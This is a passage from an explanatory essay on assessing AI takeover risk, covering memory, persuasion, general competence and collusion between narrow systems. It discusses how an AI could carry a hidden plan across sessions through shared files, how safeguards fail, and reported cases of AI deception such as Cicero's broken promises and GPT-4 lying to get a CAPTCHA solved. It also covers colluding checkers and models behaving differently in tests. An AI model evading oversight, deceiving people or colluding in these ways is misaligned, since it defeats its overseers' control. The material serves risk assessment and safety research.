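Memory designed in this way could make AI systems safer. Nobody can watch everything an agent does on a long task, but people can examine its memories afterwards. Investigators need an accurate record of what an agent did before they can explain why it did it. Governments might also inspect an AI system's memories to check that nobody has used a civilian product for military purposes.

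DeChant argues that an agent's own history may be easier to withhold from it than other information. An agent with internet access can look up almost any public fact, but its past is not published anywhere. If operators control the only record, they can delete the memories of past audits.

The principles help less with the mistakes that Dabas and colleagues found. A person reviewing an agent's memories has no reason to delete one that says a user skims novels, since it does harm only when the agent applies it to the wrong task. Existing products also break the fourth principle. Al-Tawaha and colleagues describe agents such as OpenClaw that read and write their memories as plain text files. People can easily read, delete or move these files, but the agent can change them too. Operators could reduce this problem by using separate software to keep a log that the agent can't alter.

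### Planning without a lasting memory

An AI system could take over without episodic memory in several ways, so keeping that memory out of AI systems would be a weaker safeguard than if takeover required it.

The simplest way is to finish the whole plan in one session. If a context window holds a million tokens, the word fragments that language models process, and an agent uses 2,000 a minute, the window lasts just over eight hours. Models often work several times faster than people, so that could be enough for several days of human work. A cyberattack might fit into this time, but plans that depend on hiring people, building factories or winning elections would not, because an agent can't speed those up much by thinking faster.

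A system could also work out the same plan again in each session. A chess program can take over a game halfway through because almost everything it needs is on the board. Similarly, a model in a familiar situation might reach the same conclusion as its predecessor without knowing that the predecessor existed. This works badly for long plans if every session has to choose the same plan. If each session has a 95% chance of doing so, the chance that 30 independent sessions all do is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. At 99% per session, it is about 74%. The method also works badly for deception, because a system can't work out from the present situation alone what lies it told last week.

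Anthropic considered this possibility in a February 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. It judged that the model probably couldn't reason well enough without visible output to keep developing a complex sabotage plan and avoid easy detection. Newer models may not have this limit.

The third way is to rely on records outside the system's official memory. An agent that can edit a shared document can leave information there for its next session. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (Das, Tay and colleagues, 2026) found that removing an agent's memory tool reduced how often an undesirable goal carried over to later sessions, but it still carried over in 11% of runs because files remained. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* makes a similar point about models that seem to have no memory because they see only their current input. Shared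 code and documents can become part of that input.

A system can also keep what it has gained, such as money in an account or a new permission, after losing its memory of gaining it, though it may have to rediscover what it has.

People can find plans more easily in outside records than in a private memory. In an April 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic argued that a complex plan would probably be detected if it spread to hundreds of copies of the model over a few days, because the copies communicate through text that people or automated monitors check. The argument depends on how good the monitoring is, and it is weaker for a short plan that only a few copies need to share.

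### What the absence of memory rules out

An assessor can test for lasting memory by giving the system a harmless but unusual fact, ending the session and checking in a new one whether the fact affects its answers. If it does, the assessor removes the places where the fact could be stored, one at a time, to find the one responsible. A negative result doesn't rule out lasting memory, because the system might not have saved that particular fact, so the assessor also has to list every file, message and database that the system can write to and later read.

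If the system really has no memory store that lasts between sessions, no further training and no outside record, it can't learn the timing of audits from experience or keep a long deception consistent across sessions. Its goals also can't change gradually over months of use, so test results remain valid for longer. These limits make a long, concealed plan much less likely.

But a system without memory could still carry out a plan that fits into one session, or a simple plan that it can reconstruct each time. A person could also keep track of the plan and use the system for one step at a time, and a launch controller that acts only on its present readings could cause a catastrophe. So an existential catastrophe doesn't require episodic memory, and a takeover by a sufficiently capable system probably doesn't either.

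## Step 5: Measure its ability to manipulate people

Memory can help a system keep a long deception consistent, but the deception is useless unless somebody believes it. Manipulation is one of the four candidates because a system with few physical means can act through people. A program that only sends text can't open a valve, but it could persuade an engineer to open one. People also have passwords, bank accounts and legal authority that a program lacks.

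An assessor needs to find out how strongly a system influences people and why, because some systems change people's minds without planning to.

### Influence with and without a plan

A recommender system chooses which videos, posts or products to show someone. A simple one estimates how likely the person is to click on each item and shows the ones with the highest estimates. If people click on angry stories, it shows them more angry stories, and some viewers may become angrier. This influence is a side effect, because the system's calculation includes clicks but not viewers' opinions.

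If engineers train the recommender on results over a long period, influencing viewers can become a way to get more clicks rather than a side effect. Suppose a viewer will see 1,000 items in a year and clicks on 5% of balanced news reports but only 2% of angry ones. A recommender that optimizes only for the next click shows balanced reports all year and gets 50 clicks. But suppose seeing 100 angry items would change the viewer, who would then click on 10% of them. Showing angry items all year would get 2 clicks from the first 100 and 90 from the other 900, for a total of 92. A recommender trained on the year's total could therefore learn to change the viewer's tastes, even if it represented nothing about the viewer except a history of clicks.

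These figures are invented, but they show why the planning horizon from Step 3 matters here too. But even the long-term recommender wouldn't use the public's anger for any further goal, and its operators can change what it maximises. It might contribute to a catastrophe by leaving a society too divided to deal with some other threat, but it wouldn't be taking power.

When an AI system persuades people on request, a person chooses the aim. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) describes experiments in which chatbots steered shoppers towards sponsored products. Only 22.3% of the shoppers the chatbots actively tried to persuade noticed any bias. Here the seller chose the aim, so the persuasion could be considered misuse or ordinary salesmanship.

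A system can also decide on its own to manipulate people as a step in its plan. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) describes how GPT-4 pretended to be a human with a visual impairment to get a person to solve a test that websites use to keep out automated programs. People had set the task, but the model came up with the lie. This kind of manipulation matters most for takeover, because the system decides whom to influence and what to do with the result.

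### How persuasive AI models are

Most of the large experiments test how well models persuade people when asked to. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 adults in the UK. Each participant rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, exchanged two to ten rounds of messages with a model that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

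Models told only to be as persuasive as possible shifted opinion by 8.3 points on average. Telling them to focus on facts and evidence raised this to 10.6. Giving them information about the participant added less than one point, though many people had expected a large effect. Making a model ten times larger added about 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart.

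A model's size is a poor guide to how persuasive it is. The researchers had a small, freely available model draft at least twelve replies at each turn. A second model, trained on earlier conversations, picked the reply it predicted would be most convincing. This raised the small model's effect on opinion from about 6 points to 9, which matched or beat one of the GPT-4o versions. The most persuasive combination of methods would have shifted opinion by an estimated 15.9 points, but nearly 30% of the factual claims it produced were inaccurate.

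Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with skilled people. Their human persuaders included world champion debaters, who chose the issues, did paid research and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. The AI models still came out ahead:

| Human persuaders | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|
| Members of the public | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
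| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters, after coaching with the AI that beat them | 4.1 |
| The same coached debaters, against an AI slowed to human speed | 0.0 |

The last row suggests that the AI's advantage comes from its speed and the length of its messages. The unrestricted AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the debaters disappeared. The participants were also very bad at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that the other side had lied was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were inaccurate.

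In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI model or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for years. Compared with a conversation about an unrelated topic, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence.

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people and compared the models with campaign advertisements. The models raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees charged to state residents by 20.3 percentage points, while a video advertisement raised it by 13.5. On the minimum wage, the models moved opinion by 13.6 points, but a technical fault had replaced the advertisement with a blank page, so Chen and colleagues used an estimate from an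 earlier study, which was 5.9 points after adjustment. The comparison also slightly favors the models, because the advertisements lasted a minute at most, while a typical conversation ran to seven turns.

They found that telling models to use facts and evidence did not make them more persuasive overall, and it cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0. This complicates the idea that AI persuades people through facts. Making many claims may explain much of the AI's advantage in the British experiments, even if it isn't the best approach for every model.

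### Frequent attempts and successful ones

These experiments don't distinguish manipulation from changing somebody's mind with true and relevant facts. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tried to make that distinction in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. Their study treats manipulation as influence that gets around a person's ability to reason, and it measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics separately from how often people change their beliefs or behaviour.

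The study had 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India, and covered public policy, finance and health. About a third read one-sided information cards instead of talking to an AI. The others talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal, such as getting them to favour a riskier investment. The researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics with half of these people. For the rest, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone. Participants then made choices that they believed involved real money, such as whether to give up part of their bonus for a trial of a food supplement.

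The researchers used another language model to look for eight tactics in the policy conversations, including appeals to guilt, appeals to fear and false urgency. At least one appeared in 30.3% of replies when they told the model to manipulate, and in 8.8% when they gave it only a goal. An assessor should take the second figure seriously, because the model used those tactics without being told to. Some of them may be fairly mild, however, since appeals to fear are common in ordinary political argument.

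More frequent attempts at manipulation didn't reliably bring more success. On policy, the two versions of the model did about equally well, although one used manipulative tactics more than three times as often. Participants were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to change them where it disparaged another group. These are correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear with people who were already resisting.

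Success also depended on the subject and the country. The model was most effective in finance and least effective in health, where the version without manipulative instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing preferences. Results in India mostly differed from those in the other two countries. A system that fails to manipulate people on one subject or in one country might still succeed in another, so an assessor should test it on the decisions and people it will deal with.

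### What a shift in opinion shows about takeover

The experiments show that current models can change what people say in a survey and, sometimes, what they do with a small sum of money. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, cautions that behaviour in DeepMind's laboratory setting doesn't necessarily predict behaviour elsewhere. *How do AI models persuade?*, the UK AI Security Institute's summary of the 2025 experiments, reported little evidence that anyone was using such systems for malicious persuasion on a large scale.

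Much of the effect also fades. In the 2025 experiments, GPT-4o's effect had fallen to about 40% of its original size after a month. In the 2026 experiments, among participants who gave their opinions again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect.

Suppose 5% of a country's voters had one such conversation and kept a shift of 1.9 points. The average shift across the electorate would be 0.05 × 1.9, or about 0.1 points. That could matter in a very close vote, and repeated conversations might do more. But most people won't discuss housing policy with a chatbot for 15 minutes without being paid.

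Takeover wouldn't necessarily require a change in public opinion, though. A system might need only a few people to grant it a permission, dismiss a warning or put off shutting it down. Those people have professional training, colleagues to consult and a good deal to lose, which could make them harder to manipulate than survey participants. But they may also work with the same system every day for a year and come to trust it. None of these experiments tested a long working relationship, so their results could overstate or understate the danger. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026), a September study from the research organisation FAR.AI, surveyed eight experts, who disagreed widely about which persuasion scenarios were riskiest.

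### Cicero, a negotiator that only played a game

Cicero, which Meta built in 2022, could negotiate, plan and apparently deceive, but only within the board game Diplomacy. Seven players, each controlling a European power, compete for territory and rarely get far without allies. They negotiate in private, make promises they are free to break, and then all move at once.

Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, describe how Cicero combined a planner with a language model. To predict what another player would do, the planner assumed that they would choose the way of playing with the highest value of:

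expected result − λ × difference from typical human play

Cicero learned to estimate the expected result by playing against itself. It predicted typical human play from the board and the conversation so far, using records of real games. The larger λ is, the more the predicted player follows habit instead of looking for any advantage. Cicero then picked moves that did well against these predictions, and the language model wrote messages to fit the moves. Filters removed messages that made no sense or gave away too much.

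Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people who had not been told it was an AI. It scored 25.8% on average, compared with their 12.4%, and ranked in the top tenth of players who played more than one game. None of its opponents said during a game that they thought it was an AI.

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they had made Cicero "largely honest and helpful" to the players it talked to. Park and colleagues disagreed after reading the game records. In one game Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea and then promised to defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England was convinced, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. A change of mind can't explain this, because Cicero agreed to the invasion before it made the promise. Another time, a technical fault took Cicero offline for ten minutes, and it told the other players it had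 been on the phone with its girlfriend.

Cicero's design may explain why the attempt to make it honest produced these results. The planner tied each message to the moves Cicero intended for the current turn. For later turns, the intentions came from a model that imitated human players, who lie a lot in Diplomacy. Cicero also recalculated its plan after every message, so a promise that matched the plan when Cicero sent it could conflict with the plan by the time Cicero moved. The claim about a girlfriend probably came from the language model imitating human excuses, since the planner dealt only with moves on the board.

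A later experiment suggests that deception wasn't the main reason Cicero won. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) organised 24 games between humans and copies of Cicero. The copies won 20. They filled 99 of the 168 seats, so they would have won about 14 games if everyone had been equally good. But they were worse negotiators than the humans. When Cicero suggested a move that a human hadn't planned, it persuaded the human 10.9% of the time, whereas humans persuaded each other 21.1% of the time.

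Cicero also seemed to break its commitments less often than humans did. The researchers' software flagged broken commitments in 0.8% of Cicero's messages to humans and 1.5% of the messages humans sent each other, but the software was unreliable, and only about half of the flagged cases were real. The results are compatible with those of Park and colleagues, whose examples show that Cicero could deceive but don't show how often it did. In games among copies of Cicero, the ability to talk made almost no difference to the score.

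Cicero posed no danger to anyone outside the game. It sent messages only to the other players and could at most persuade them to make a bad move. Winning gave it control only of supply centres on the board. Its planner couldn't represent money, computers or its own operators, so it couldn't have sought power over them. It also didn't model how a conversation might affect its relationship with a player in later turns.

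The case shows that a system can combine negotiation, deception and planning and still be ordinary software. It provides much less evidence about an agent that negotiates equally well and also understands institutions, spends money and can email anyone.

### Whether persuasion is enough, or necessary, for takeover

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, expects that an AI much smarter than people would be very good at manipulating them, because it would have learned how from them. Park and colleagues quote his further point that less intelligent things very rarely control more intelligent ones. If a system could persuade almost anyone, it could get past every safeguard that depends on a human decision.

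The experiments partly support this argument. AI already beats the best human persuaders that researchers have tested, but mainly by producing more text faster, and people can only read and take in so much. At human speed, the AI was about as good as a coached debater, a level of skill that doesn't usually let people take control of a country. A much more capable system might find ways of influencing people that nobody has discovered, but there is little sign of this so far, since larger models and personal information have brought only small gains. However, the tests of personal information gave the models only a few facts about each participant, so they don't rule out a larger gain for a system that has interacted with someone for years.

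Institutions can also limit what a persuasive system can achieve. Suppose a system has a 30% chance of persuading any one official to grant it a dangerous permission. If three officials must all agree and they decide independently, its chance is 0.3³, or 2.7%. If any of twenty officials can grant the permission alone, and those who refuse don't warn the others, the same system's chance is 1 − 0.7²⁰, or about 99.9%. An assessor should therefore find out who can approve what, and whether people report suspicious requests.

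Rival persuaders also limit an AI's ability to manipulate people. An official who hears one system's case can ask a colleague, or another AI, for the case against it. If both sides have equally good AI, much of the advantage may cancel out. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the companies supplying the models could still favor one side by deciding which positions their models will argue for. They also note that labeling messages as AI-generated hasn't made them less persuasive.

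Persuasion isn't strictly necessary for takeover either. A system could break into computers, which Step 6 considers, or a human ally could do the persuading for it. People might also, without being tricked, hand over one decision after another because the system made those decisions well and cheaply.

Concealment is harder to do without, because a system that needed months to gain power, and whose plans would alarm its operators, would have to keep them from finding out. Hiding its plans counts as deception even if the system never argues with anyone, and behaving well in tests might be enough to hide them. This may take much less skill than persuading a sceptical stranger, so a system that scores poorly on persuasion could still do it.

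### Testing a particular system

To test persuasive ability, the assessor can copy the best features of these experiments. The test needs a control group, participants who resemble the people the system will deal with, a choice that makes participants give up something real, and a follow-up after several months. The system should run at its normal speed, because slowing it down removed its advantage over the debaters.

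The assessor can test whether a system manipulates people as part of a plan by varying whether manipulation would help it. Suppose an agent has to report on its work to a supervisor, and the assessor plants a fact that would make a careful supervisor reject the work. In half of the trials, the supervisor's approval decides whether the agent can finish its task. In the other half, approval is automatic and the agent knows this. An agent that leaves out the fact equally often in both halves may simply write poor reports. If it leaves out the fact mainly when approval is at stake, it is probably choosing its words for their effect on the supervisor. The assessor should then treat the supervisor's approval as a barrier that the agent may try to get past, even if the report is pleasant in tone and every sentence in it is true.

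## Step 6: Judge how general its competence is

Cicero, the Diplomacy program in Step 5, could plan, negotiate and deceive, but only within the board game. A person who negotiates that well can usually also read a contract, open a bank account and work out who has the authority to fire them. Cicero's lack of this general competence may be what separates it from a system that could take over.

### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

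*Keep the Future Human* sorts AI systems by three properties. Autonomy is independence of action, generality is breadth of scope and adaptability, and intelligence is competence at cognitive tasks. The essay defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that matches or exceeds the most capable humans in all three.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus borrows this scheme, credits the essay for it and gives examples:

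| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence in its own field |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Low | Low | High |
| Robotic lawn mower | High | Low | Low |
| Future self-driving car that outperforms every human driver | High | Low | High |
| AGI | High | High | High |

According to the Consensus, AlphaFold and the lawn mower are easy to control, while systems with all three properties are the hardest. The car would pose a negligible loss-of-control risk because it isn't very general.

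*Keep the Future Human* argues that developers can build extremely capable "Tool AI" without combining all three properties, and that people can govern the risks of such tools like those of other powerful technologies. It proposes making developers strictly liable for harm from systems that combine all three, and protecting the makers of more limited systems from that liability. The argument is much stronger for loss of control than for misuse, because a person can supply the autonomy that a tool lacks (see Step 2).

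### Why low generality might keep a car under control

The car is the hardest of these examples to judge, because it would drive without supervision and do so better than anyone. The Consensus doesn't explain why low generality would make the car safe, but there is a plausible argument that it would.

To stay out of people's control, the car would have to do much more than drive. Its owner can stop charging it, the police can block the road and the manufacturer can replace its software. The car would have to find electricity, get into the manufacturer's computers, pay somebody for repairs and hide what it was doing. Superhuman driving might get it round a roadblock but wouldn't help with the rest.

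Invented figures can show how much generality matters. Suppose an escape requires five different kinds of task, and failure at any of them ends the attempt. If the chances of success are independent, a generalist that succeeds 80% of the time at each task escapes with a probability of 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A specialist that succeeds 99.9% of the time at one task and 5% of the time at the other four escapes with a probability of 0.999 × 0.05⁴, or about six in a million, and raising the 99.9% to 100% would barely change that.

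But this assumes that the strong skill can't substitute for the missing ones, which seems true of driving but not of hacking. A system that can break into computers might steal money instead of earning it, and copy itself to other machines instead of persuading anyone to keep it running. If that raised its chance of success at each of the other four tasks from 5% to 60%, it would escape about 13% of the time. So which fields a system has mastered matters more than how many.

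The argument also assumes that the car has low generality. Engineers might achieve superhuman driving by training a program only on roads, or by adapting a general model that was also trained on text about batteries, police and software updates. Both cars would be used for driving, but only the first would have low generality. An assessor has to find out which kind of car it is, as in the later assessment of a driverless car.

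### A few powerful skills and an understanding of power

For Carlsmith, a system can have advanced capability without general intelligence. It qualifies if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that confer significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion or manipulation, and business, military or political strategy.

This bar is deliberately low and includes some systems that might not be very threatening even in large numbers. The tasks that confer power also change as the world changes. For example, skill at hacking gives more power in a country that runs its banks and power stations on networked computers than in one that keeps paper ledgers.

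Carlsmith thinks specialised systems could still be very dangerous if they could also plan and understand power. A system highly skilled at breaking into computers and copying itself could spread widely. One specialised in science could design a new virus, and one specialised in social manipulation could swing an election.

The understanding of power is what Carlsmith calls strategic awareness. An agent has it if the model of the world behind its plans can represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people and its surroundings. Carlsmith suggests two questions that such a model should be able to answer about as well as humans can:

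- What would happen if the system had more computing power?
- What would happen if it tried to stop people from turning it off?

AlphaGo is a good test case because it plans and is superhuman at Go. More computing power would help it win by letting it examine more moves, so this form of power would serve its objective. But its model contains only the Go board, so it can predict what will happen if it plays a stone but can't represent a computer. It fails the second question for the same reason, because its model doesn't include its operators or the possibility of being switched off.

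Carlsmith thought the self-driving cars of 2021 would fail too. They seemed to combine route planning on a fairly simple map with short-term predictions of what other road users would do, though Carlsmith hadn't investigated this in detail.

A large language model can discuss both questions at length. Carlsmith points out that training a system on huge amounts of internet text is a poor way to limit what it understands about its strategic situation. Even if developers removed some information, a sophisticated system might infer it from the rest. But a system has strategic awareness only if it also uses that knowledge when it plans.

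An assessor can test this by giving an agent a long calculation and leaving idle computers within its reach, without mentioning them. In half of the trials the extra machines would speed up the work, and in the other half they would make no difference. An agent that uses them mainly when they help is taking the value of computing power into account. It therefore passes Carlsmith's first question in practice, though using the machines isn't misbehaviour if it has permission. If the agent ignores the machines, the result is less informative, because some advanced models have recognised tests and behaved differently in them.

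### Broad knowledge without broad skill

The two accounts seem to disagree about a program that is superb at hacking and bad at everything else. In the table above, it would be in the same row as the car, with high autonomy, low generality and high intelligence in its own field. Carlsmith's account implies it could be a serious threat, provided it had strategic awareness.

Separating knowledge from skill resolves much of the disagreement. Strategic awareness requires fairly broad knowledge but not equally broad skill. The hacking program would have to know that people own the computers it uses, that they would object to losing them, and that machines need electricity and somebody to pay for it. It wouldn't have to be good at running a power station or a bank.

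Without that knowledge, the hacking program would be more like the computer viruses in Step 1. It might spread quickly and do enormous damage, but it couldn't plan around people's attempts to stop it. A program that had the knowledge could do so even if it were bad at unrelated tasks, such as writing letters. So takeover probably doesn't require excellence in many fields, but it probably does require a broad model of the world, at least if the system has to plan the takeover itself.

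I would hold even the second half of that loosely, a careful reader might say, and Carlsmith supplies the reason.

The assumption that an AI system will need the same abilities humans use for a task has a poor track record. People might have expected a program to need high-level planning to play StarCraft, or a big-picture understanding of its surroundings to drive a car, but neither turned out to be clearly true. A human trying to seize power would need to understand institutions, but an AI system might find a way to do it that no human would use.

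### Narrow systems that are superhuman in one field

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct case that narrowness protects people. It notes that narrow systems already outperform people at predicting protein structures, playing chess and detecting cancer in medical images. Such systems can beat powerful general models in their own fields, but they are unlikely to have the general knowledge needed to escape human control.

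Bengio and his co-authors propose a way to build more of these narrow systems. A general AI that answers questions but has no goals of its own would generate training data in one chosen field, and developers would train the narrow system on that data. If that field gave the system no expertise in skills such as persuasion and hacking, developers could have strong assurances that it couldn't escape control by itself, even if it were superhuman at its task.

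Bengio and colleagues base the proposal on their argument that an AI system needs intelligence, goals and the means to act on the world before it can pose the dangers they describe. Narrow training limits the system's intelligence to one field. Developers can also limit its actions to that field, for example by letting it operate only a car or a drug-discovery robot. Neither restriction removes its goals, so they consider a system with no goals safer still.

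The assurance has two exceptions. Several narrow agents with complementary skills might work together (see Step 7), or a narrow system might find a way to create more capable versions of itself.

The second exception is more serious in some fields than in others. A program that looks for tumours in scans has no obvious way to build a better AI system, but a program that specialises in AI research is made for that task, and what it builds could be general even if the program itself is not. An assessor should therefore treat a narrow system as reassuring only if it lacks skill in AI research, as well as in persuasion and hacking. Programming is a borderline case, because the tools for training AI are software.

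### AI systems that do AI research

If AI systems became as good as the best researchers at an AI company, the company could run many copies of them on the computers it had used to train them. Bengio and colleagues expect this to speed up work on the next generation of systems. In principle, it could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors without human involvement. Far more powerful systems that pose severe risks might then arrive soon after systems that pose moderate risks.

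AI can do a great deal of research work without reaching that point. Suppose AI does a share *s* of the work instantly, while people do the rest at their usual speed. The whole process then becomes faster by a factor of:

1 / (1 − s)

If AI does half of the work, research goes twice as fast. If it does 90%, research goes ten times as fast, and the remaining human work takes up all of the time. If that work is deciding which experiments are worth running, the AI's judgment matters more than how much code it can write.

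The current evidence is also weakest for judgment. In the METR tests described in Step 3, models were improving rapidly at AI research but still struggled to design useful evaluations. This suggests that people still contribute something important, though this may change soon.

The Singapore Consensus reports that developers now use AI to automate major parts of their internal safety and oversight work, and warns that people may struggle to verify the results. If the same kind of model helps build and test its successor, a mistake or a deception could pass through both stages.

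The models METR tested are general. A truly narrow system that builds a general successor is still hypothetical, and it might never be the easiest way to automate AI research.

### Whether powerful specialists will be narrow

Specialisation has advantages. Carlsmith gives the example of a smartphone, whose torch and camera are worse than the best separate ones. A system skilled at one kind of scientific research, but not at hacking, persuasion, investing or military strategy, seems about as useful for curing cancer as a general one and much less dangerous.

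But people carry smartphones anyway, because one device is more convenient than five. A factory with highly specialised robots may have to buy new ones whenever it changes its product. Separate assistants for email, scheduling and travel are harder to manage than one assistant who handles all three. Some jobs also offer too little data to learn from directly. Nobody can collect a million examples of designing a good national railway, so developers may have to train a system broadly and then adapt it to the job.

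Bengio and colleagues add a scientific reason. Learning systems benefit greatly from training on many tasks and fields, because knowledge from one field helps them reason by analogy in another. A general model may also combine pieces of knowledge into skills that nobody trained it to have. A developer who only wants a model that programs better may therefore get one that is also better at many other things.

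Recent results in hacking fit this view. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes an evaluation on a simulated company network that had passed a security design review and had no deliberately planted way in. Both of these general OpenAI models solved it, though it was the hardest such test the institute had built. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts without human help. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now.

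The AI Security Institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result doesn't show what a member of the public could do with them. Thesis9 adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from an outside evaluator, also found large gains and a clear ceiling. These are the success rates on its tests against real software and hardware:

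| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the labels are only a rough guide to how difficult a challenge is for a model. But the bottom row is still a reason not to assume that GPT-6 Astra already outperforms the best human hackers, which Carlsmith's definition requires.

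The systems that were very good at hacking in these evaluations were also general, though this doesn't show that hacking needs a general model, because the evaluations didn't include a specialised hacking program for comparison. Likewise, most of the strongest persuaders in Step 5 were general chat models. Narrow systems have done best in fields such as chess and protein structure, which have clear measures of success and confer little power by themselves. A powerful system is therefore least likely to be narrow in fields such as hacking and persuasion, where narrowness would matter most.

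### A general model with one job

Suppose an airline uses a general model to answer questions about lost luggage and instructs it to refuse everything else. The luggage assistant still isn't narrow AI, because the model can write software, draft a loan application or explain how a company's accounts department works.

The model may use its other abilities if a customer talks it out of its instructions, or if the airline later connects it to the booking system. It may also apply an unrelated skill to its assigned job, which a lawn mower can't do because it has no other skills. For example, a sufficiently capable agent asked to find a missing suitcase might break into another airline's database.

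Developers have several ways to restrict a general model, but they don't all make it less general:

| Measure | What it changes | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and training to refuse | What the model usually does | Users find ways round them |
| A sandbox that isolates the model | What it can reach | Somebody connects it to more systems, or it finds a gap |
| Unlearning, which is training that suppresses a skill | What it can do | Further training brings the skill back |
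| Filtering the original training data | What it learns in the first place | The filter misses something, or the model infers it |
| Training a separate narrow model | What it learns in the first place | The chosen field includes a skill that confers power |

Instructions and refusals are the weakest evidence that a system's competence is narrow. The Singapore Consensus cites a competition in which participants found more than 60,000 successful ways past the guardrails of 19 AI systems in public use. Unlearning is stronger evidence because it tries to remove the capability itself, but even the methods designed to resist tampering have withstood only a few hundred steps of hostile retraining. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data seems more durable. In one experiment on biological hazards, it made a model more than ten times as resistant to relearning that material as methods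 applied after the initial training did.

An assessor should therefore test the underlying model as well as the finished product. The AI Security Institute switches off the safeguards, which is sensible here because it measures what the model can do if they fail. The tests should cover AI research and every skill on Carlsmith's list, and include some tasks far from the system's official job. For the luggage assistant, that means asking it to find a software flaw and to plan a small business.

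## Step 7: Check what several narrow systems could do together

A security company might own one program that finds flaws in software, another that writes emails and a third that schedules work. An assessor who took each through the earlier steps would call all three narrow. The flaw-finder can't write to anyone, the email writer can't break into a computer, and the scheduler can't do either. If they were connected, the three programs could pick a target, find a way in and trick an employee into opening it.

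In Step 6, a single specialist had about six chances in a million of completing an escape that took five kinds of task. Five specialists that each succeed 99.9% of the time at a different task would complete it about 99.5% of the time (0.999⁵), if each could always pass its work to the next. If each of the four hand-offs works only 90% of the time, the figure drops to 65%, and if each works half the time, it drops to 6%, so the reliability of the hand-offs can matter more than the specialists' skills.

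Testing every combination is impractical, because even ten systems form 1,013 groups of two or more. Evaluators can instead map which systems can send something to which others, then assess each connected group as if it were one system. The map should include indirect routes, such as shared files, market prices and people who copy text from one screen to another.

### Parts that plan only when joined

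People sometimes combine systems on purpose, as Meta did when it joined a planner to a language model to make Cicero (see Step 5).

Systems that can't plan separately may be able to plan when combined. Suppose one program predicts how warm a house will be under any heating schedule, and another picks the highest number from a list. The first never chooses anything and the second has no model of the world, so neither is a planner by the definition in Step 3. But if an engineer uses the first to score a thousand schedules and the second to pick the one with the highest score, the combined system is a planner. Assessing each program separately would miss this.

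The program that coordinates the narrow systems is now often a general language model that calls them as tools. Such a group isn't narrow in any useful sense, because the general model can work out new uses for the tools. The assessor should therefore judge the group's breadth by the breadth of the general model.

### Collusion between specialists

Collusion is cooperation between systems towards something their operators didn't authorise. Bengio and colleagues name it as one of the exceptions to their view that narrow systems are less worrying.

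To collude deliberately, systems would need a way to exchange messages, information about what the others can do, and objectives that cooperation would serve. A tumour scanner, for example, has none of these. A system with all three would already have a good deal of information about its situation, so deliberate collusion probably requires at least one system with fairly broad knowledge, even if its skills are narrow.

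Training can produce something similar without any such knowledge. In the hide-and-seek experiment in Step 3, the hiders were rewarded as a team and learned to work together. If a company trains one program to write sales contracts and another to check them, and rewards both for monthly revenue, the checker may learn to approve bad contracts even though neither program has any representation of the other.

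An assessor can test whether two systems have learned to coordinate by replacing one with an independently trained program. If a contract checker approves 98% of its partner's contracts but only 80% of equally good ones from the replacement, the pair has learned something that its designers probably didn't intend. Training and rewarding the two systems separately makes this less likely.

### The flash crash of 2010

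Systems can also do damage together when nobody designed them to interact and they don't cooperate. On 6 May 2010, automated trading programs contributed to a US stock market collapse that lasted minutes. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes at length from the joint findings of two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission.

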